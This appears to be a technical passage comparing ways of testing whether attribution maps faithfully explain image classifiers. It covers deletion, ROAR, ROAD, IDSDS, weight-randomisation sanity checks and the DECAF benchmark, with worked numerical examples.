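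A label test, which measures when the input crosses a class boundary, can disagree with a test on probabilities. Suppose that removing four features in one order takes the probability of A from 0.98 to 0.55, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.10, while another order takes it from 0.98 to 0.94, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.10. The first order has the smaller area under the probability curve, 0.53 against 0.58, but the label changes after two removals in the second order and only after all four in the first.

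Both kinds of test are in current use. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) scores deletion on text by how often the label flips, and notes that this measures boundary crossings rather than the size of the change in probability. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports deletion and insertion on ImageNet, along with a test that tracks accuracy as the highest- or lowest-scoring regions are removed.

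Label tests come closest to treating a classifier as a set of class regions. But they reach the boundary by blanking out whole parts of the input, while boundary methods such as BIG look for tiny changes that reach it. A map that describes the nearest boundary well could therefore do badly on a label test.

### Replacement values and the order of removal

Suppose the test replaces features with their averages, and that x₂ averages 1 while the other features average 0. Removing x₂ from the input (1, 1, 1, 1) then changes nothing. When features are removed in the order the score map ranks them, the score of A now goes from 10 to 6, 6, 4 and 3, and the area rises from 3.75 to 5.63. A map that ranked x₂ last would get 4.88, so the score map is no longer the best one, even though neither it nor the classifier has changed.

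For photographs, Gevaert and colleagues describe a drawback of each common replacement for removed pixels. The average colour barely alters a pixel that was already close to it. Random noise destroys more information but adds sharp detail that photographs don't have. Blurring avoids the sharp detail but may leave the information in place. With the video classifiers that Trędowicz and colleagues studied, one can instead drop patches from the sequence without replacing them, but the classifier then has to process a shorter sequence.

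*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement for this reason. It also produces its attributions by directly optimising the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. This suits someone who wants the most effective order of removal, but a good score on the same test is not independent evidence that the map is faithful.

The order of removal matters too. Some researchers remove the least important features first, so a large area under the curve is good. Trędowicz and colleagues point out that this duplicates insertion, since removing the lowest-ranked 30% of an image leaves the same picture as restoring the highest-ranked 70%. It is still a different test from deletion. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 with both orders of removal, using the average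 colour as the replacement. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because a method can be good at finding the few most important pixels and poor at sorting the rest.

### Retraining after removal

The main objection to all these tests is that a photograph with half its pixels greyed out is unlike anything the network saw in training. The network's output may fall because the picture is unfamiliar, not because those pixels mattered. Li and Ting excluded made-up inputs from DFAX's explanations for the same reason.

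In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged the same way reached 63.53%, so the photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network couldn't use it.

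Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), includes this step. It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked share of the pixels, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A large drop in the new network's accuracy is evidence for the map. Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. With the worst possible ranking, accuracy stayed level under ROAR until all 12 uninformative features were removed. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking.

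In ROAR tests on three large photograph collections, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that discards negative signals) did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. Averaging the squared gradients of several noisy copies of each image did far better.

Retraining solves the problem of strange inputs, but it changes the model under test. The classifier described earlier uses only the first of two thermometers that always agree. If that thermometer is removed because a correct map highlights it, the retrained classifier learns to use the second and loses no accuracy, so the map gets a bad score. DFAX credits both thermometers, and removing both would lower accuracy. ROAR therefore tends to reward maps that find everything associated with the class, whether or not the original model used it. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out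 of their comparison because they wanted to evaluate explanations of a particular model.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why ordinary methods did so badly. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves the pixels with negative scores in place, and these can be informative. Part of a kite may get a negative score for "kite" because it raises the scores of other classes even more. The retrained network can still recognise the kite from that part.

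Cai and colleagues therefore keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest. In the version that takes the least compute, they retrain only the last layer, which also keeps the model closer to the original. Integrated gradients then beat plain and smoothed gradients on three small datasets. Cai and colleagues count this in the test's favour because they expected it on theoretical grounds. But the test is meant to show which method is best, so a result that matches their expectation is weak evidence that it works. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, with full retraining, and found little difference between the methods.

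On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues compared accuracy after keeping the top-ranked pixels with accuracy after removing those with the largest scores of either sign. Integrated gradients scored 21.5 on a ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on a Swin network. An uninformative ranking would score about 0. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may cancel along the path from the baseline to the input. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², with the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give both features zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

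### Filling the holes less visibly

Another flaw in ROAR is that the removed pixels leave a visible hole. Suppose the classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right". Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest removes the object, but the retrained network can still infer the class from the hole's position. Rong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks on only the outlines of the removed areas. The best of these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

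Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for their values together. It also adds a little random noise to make the filled area harder to detect. With ROAD, the correlation between the rankings from the two orders of removal rose from about 0 to about 0.6. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so Rong and colleagues skip the retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%.

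Cai and colleagues object to ROAD because many methods explain the change from a particular baseline. If a map explains the difference between a photograph and a black image, filling the removed pixels with neighbouring colours tests a different change. When the removed pixels are scattered, this filling also restores much of what the test was meant to remove, because nearby pixels in a photograph are so similar.

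The shape of the removed area has a large effect on the ROAR score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) used ROAR on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, to compare two ways of removing pixels that don't involve a model. A retrained network was 71% accurate when half the pixels were removed at random, but 28% accurate when the removed half formed a single random rectangle.

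Smoothing a map makes the test remove pixels in blocks. Song and colleagues blurred maps from several methods, and the blurred versions got better average scores in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. They prove that such processing can't add information about the model, because it uses only the map. A better ROAR or ROAD score may therefore come from smoothness alone, although blurring may also remove noise that hid the useful part of the map.

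### Teaching the model to expect a missing patch

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) make the altered images familiar to the network without training a new one for each attribution method. Their benchmark, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), divides each image into 16 patches. They first continue training the network on ImageNet with one patch blanked out in half of the images. The patch is chosen at random, so its position gives no information about the class.

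Then they delete one patch at a time from each test image and record the drop in the class score:

dₘ = f(x) − f(x without patch m)

The method's score is the rank correlation between these drops and each patch's total attribution, averaged over all images. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.

The extra training hardly affected a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy, which went from 76.1% to 76.9%. With the most damaging patch missing, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%. The ranking of attribution methods also changed, but not drastically, and had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking from the same test without extra training.

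The best general-purpose method on the ResNet-50, integrated gradients with a random-noise baseline, scored 0.25. BagNet-33, a network that scores small parts of an image separately and combines the results, reached 0.80 with its built-in explanation. The network's design suits a test that deletes one patch at a time.

Deleting one patch at a time is also the benchmark's main weakness. Suppose either wheel is enough for a network to recognise a bicycle, so that f = max(x₁, x₂), and both wheels are visible. Deleting either wheel alone doesn't change the score, although deleting both would lower it sharply. A patch of road that adds 0.1 to the score would therefore rank above both wheels. SHAP would give each wheel about half the credit and lose points for it.

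Hesse and colleagues also found that almost every method did worse when it explained the probability instead of the class score, and concluded that class scores are preferable. But IDSDS measures drops in the class score, so it favours maps of the class score, as the first columns of the four-feature table did. The benchmark also evaluates explanations of the retrained network, which is similar but not identical to the original. Their probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

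### Scrambling the weights

A much simpler check tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either layer by layer until no trained weights were left, or in a single layer while the others kept their trained weights. After each change, they compared the new map with the original. For a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. A map that stays almost the same after the network has lost everything it learned can't be much use for finding the network's mistakes.

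*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. It also describes a companion test that compares the maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

Later work made these verdicts less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when images are built to contain several objects but only one determines the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that integrated gradients fail when the comparison ignores the signs of the scores but pass when it includes them. This is probably because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between each pixel and its baseline, so without the signs, the picture remains visible in the map even when the gradients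 are random.

Passing the check establishes very little, because a faulty method can also pass. For example, a method that swaps the linear model's two scores would report (w₂, w₁). With weights of 5 and 1, it would give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 5, the reverse of the correct scores. It would still pass because its map changes whenever the weights do. In the video tests, Layer-CAM's maps also changed almost completely with new weights, yet the maps for different classes were very similar.

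### One comparison on two benchmarks

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) compares a range of methods on IDSDS and on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose individual parts researchers can remove or replace. The study uses two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

DECAF, the method the study introduces, works with pairs of images, one intact and one without a particular part. Both start out as the same uninformative image and gradually become clear. At each stage, DECAF records the difference between the network's scores for the two images. Differences with the same sign as the final one count as evidence, and those with the opposite sign count as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, all the differences count as fragility. For example, if the differences over three equally weighted stages are −1, 2 and 3, the evidence is (2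 + 3)/3 = 1.67 and the contradiction is 0.33. Repeating this for each part and ranking the parts by evidence gives an attribution map.

The table shows rank correlations with the measured effects, averaged over the three networks. "Final difference" uses only the size of the last difference. KernelSHAP is a sampled version of SHAP. RISE masks the image at random many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to masks that leave the score high. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline image.

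| Method | FunnyBirds | ImageNet (IDSDS) |
|---|---|---|
| DECAF, nine stages | 0.406 | 0.379 |
| Final difference | 0.324 | 0.371 |
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.299 | 0.447 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.271 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.200 | 0.295 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 |
| Gradient times input | 0.019 | 0.098 |
| Smoothed gradient | −0.045 | −0.015 |

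Several methods rank differently on FunnyBirds and ImageNet. RISE scores well above DeepLIFT on FunnyBirds but well below it on ImageNet. KernelSHAP ranks first on ImageNet but fourth on FunnyBirds. The better baseline for integrated gradients is zero on one benchmark and random noise on the other.

The way each test removes parts of an image explains KernelSHAP's case. On ImageNet, KernelSHAP blanks out patches the same way the test does. On FunnyBirds, the test fills in the removed part from its surroundings or covers it with background texture, and none of the methods uses those replacements.

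The final difference is even more closely related to the ImageNet test, because it is the absolute value of the quantity the test measures. With its sign kept, it would score exactly 1. Computing it takes 17 evaluations per image, compared with 51 for the shortest version of DECAF. The test can still compare methods, but nobody needs an attribution method to estimate the effect of deleting one of 16 patches.

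A second run on FunnyBirds shows that the result depends heavily on how the test replaces the parts it removes. When the test removed parts the same way the explanation did, the final difference had an average correlation of 0.91 with the measured effects, compared with 0.32 for the unfamiliar replacements. DECAF's intermediate stages helped with the unfamiliar replacements but made the ranking worse on all three networks when the removal methods matched.

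The networks also differ widely, which the averages don't show. The next table gives each network's scores on the images it classified correctly, out of all 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECAF, five stages | 0.361 | 0.640 | 0.089 |
| Final difference | 0.378 | 0.673 | 0.062 |
| Integrated gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.252 | 0.494 | 0.137 |
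| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.194 | 0.400 | 0.125 |

DECAF's lead over integrated gradients comes entirely from the two convolutional networks. On the transformer, both versions of integrated gradients do better than DECAF, though none of the four methods does well. But on FunnyBirds, DECAF's largest gain over the final difference is on the transformer, where it scores 0.475 against 0.277. Someone using a transformer would therefore choose a different method depending on which benchmark they trusted.

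### When a feature's effect changes direction

DECAF separates contradiction from evidence because the same change can raise the output in one context and lower it in another, which a single number for the size of the effect can't show. The test used networks trained on pictures in which the colour of the wall could preserve, cancel or reverse the effect of an object's colour. Across 30 networks, contradiction correlated at 0.96 with how often the effect reversed, while the total size of the response correlated at −0.04.

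*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) shows that the problem exists even with one feature. It starts from two requirements. The first, qualitative faithfulness, concerns the sign of a score. If a feature has a positive score, raising it must raise the probability of the class and lowering it must lower that probability. A negative score requires the reverse. The requirement holds locally if it is true for small enough changes around each input, and globally if it is true for changes of any size. The strong version adds that a feature with a score of zero must have no effect. The second requirement, quantitative faithfulness, concerns the size of a score. Potyka and colleagues interpret it to mean that scores are proportional to the changes in output.

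Their example is a detector that flags readings far from zero as abnormal:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x²))

At x = −0.5, the probability of "abnormal" is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers the probability to 0.50, so the score should be negative. Raising x to 1 increases the probability to 0.73, so the score should be positive. A score of zero would wrongly imply that x has no effect. Therefore, no score can be strongly faithful to the detector over its whole range.

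Local faithfulness is possible at x = −0.5, where the gradient is −0.25. The negative sign correctly predicts that raising x by less than 1 lowers the probability. At x = −0.05, the prediction holds only for increases of less than 0.1. At x = 0, no score is strongly faithful even locally, because the gradient is zero but moving in either direction raises the probability.

Potyka and colleagues prove that every locally faithful method must essentially agree with the signs of the gradient, and they recommend the gradient for smooth models with continuous features. This result follows from defining faithfulness in terms of small changes, whereas a deletion test makes large ones. Replacing an input of −0.5 with 0 lowers the probability by 0.06, and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give 0.06. Replacing it with 1 raises the probability by 0.17, and a baseline of 1 gives −0.17. The gradient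 is −0.25. All three attributions are correct, but each describes a different change to the input.

Testing many changes at once doesn't remove the conflict. Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates, treats the scores φ as a prediction of how the output f will respond to a random change I:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

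Unlike deletion, this test uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. For the detector at x = −0.5, φ must be −0.12 to perfectly predict the effect of changing x to 0, and 0.11 to perfectly predict the effect of changing it to 1. If the test includes both changes, the best φ is a compromise that predicts neither effect perfectly.

A good fit also doesn't guarantee that an explanation has found the right features. Potyka and colleagues describe a credit model that gives low scores to everyone in an ethnic group whose members mostly have low incomes. A simple model based on income alone could closely match its scores, and anyone who used that simple model as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the credit model ignores ethnicity.

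For the detector, describing the class region works better than any score. If the detector flags a reading when the probability exceeds 0.7, "normal" covers every x between −0.92 and 0.92. This one range explains why, from −0.5, the label changes after either a fall of 0.42 or a rise of 1.42, but it doesn't show how confident the detector is on either side.
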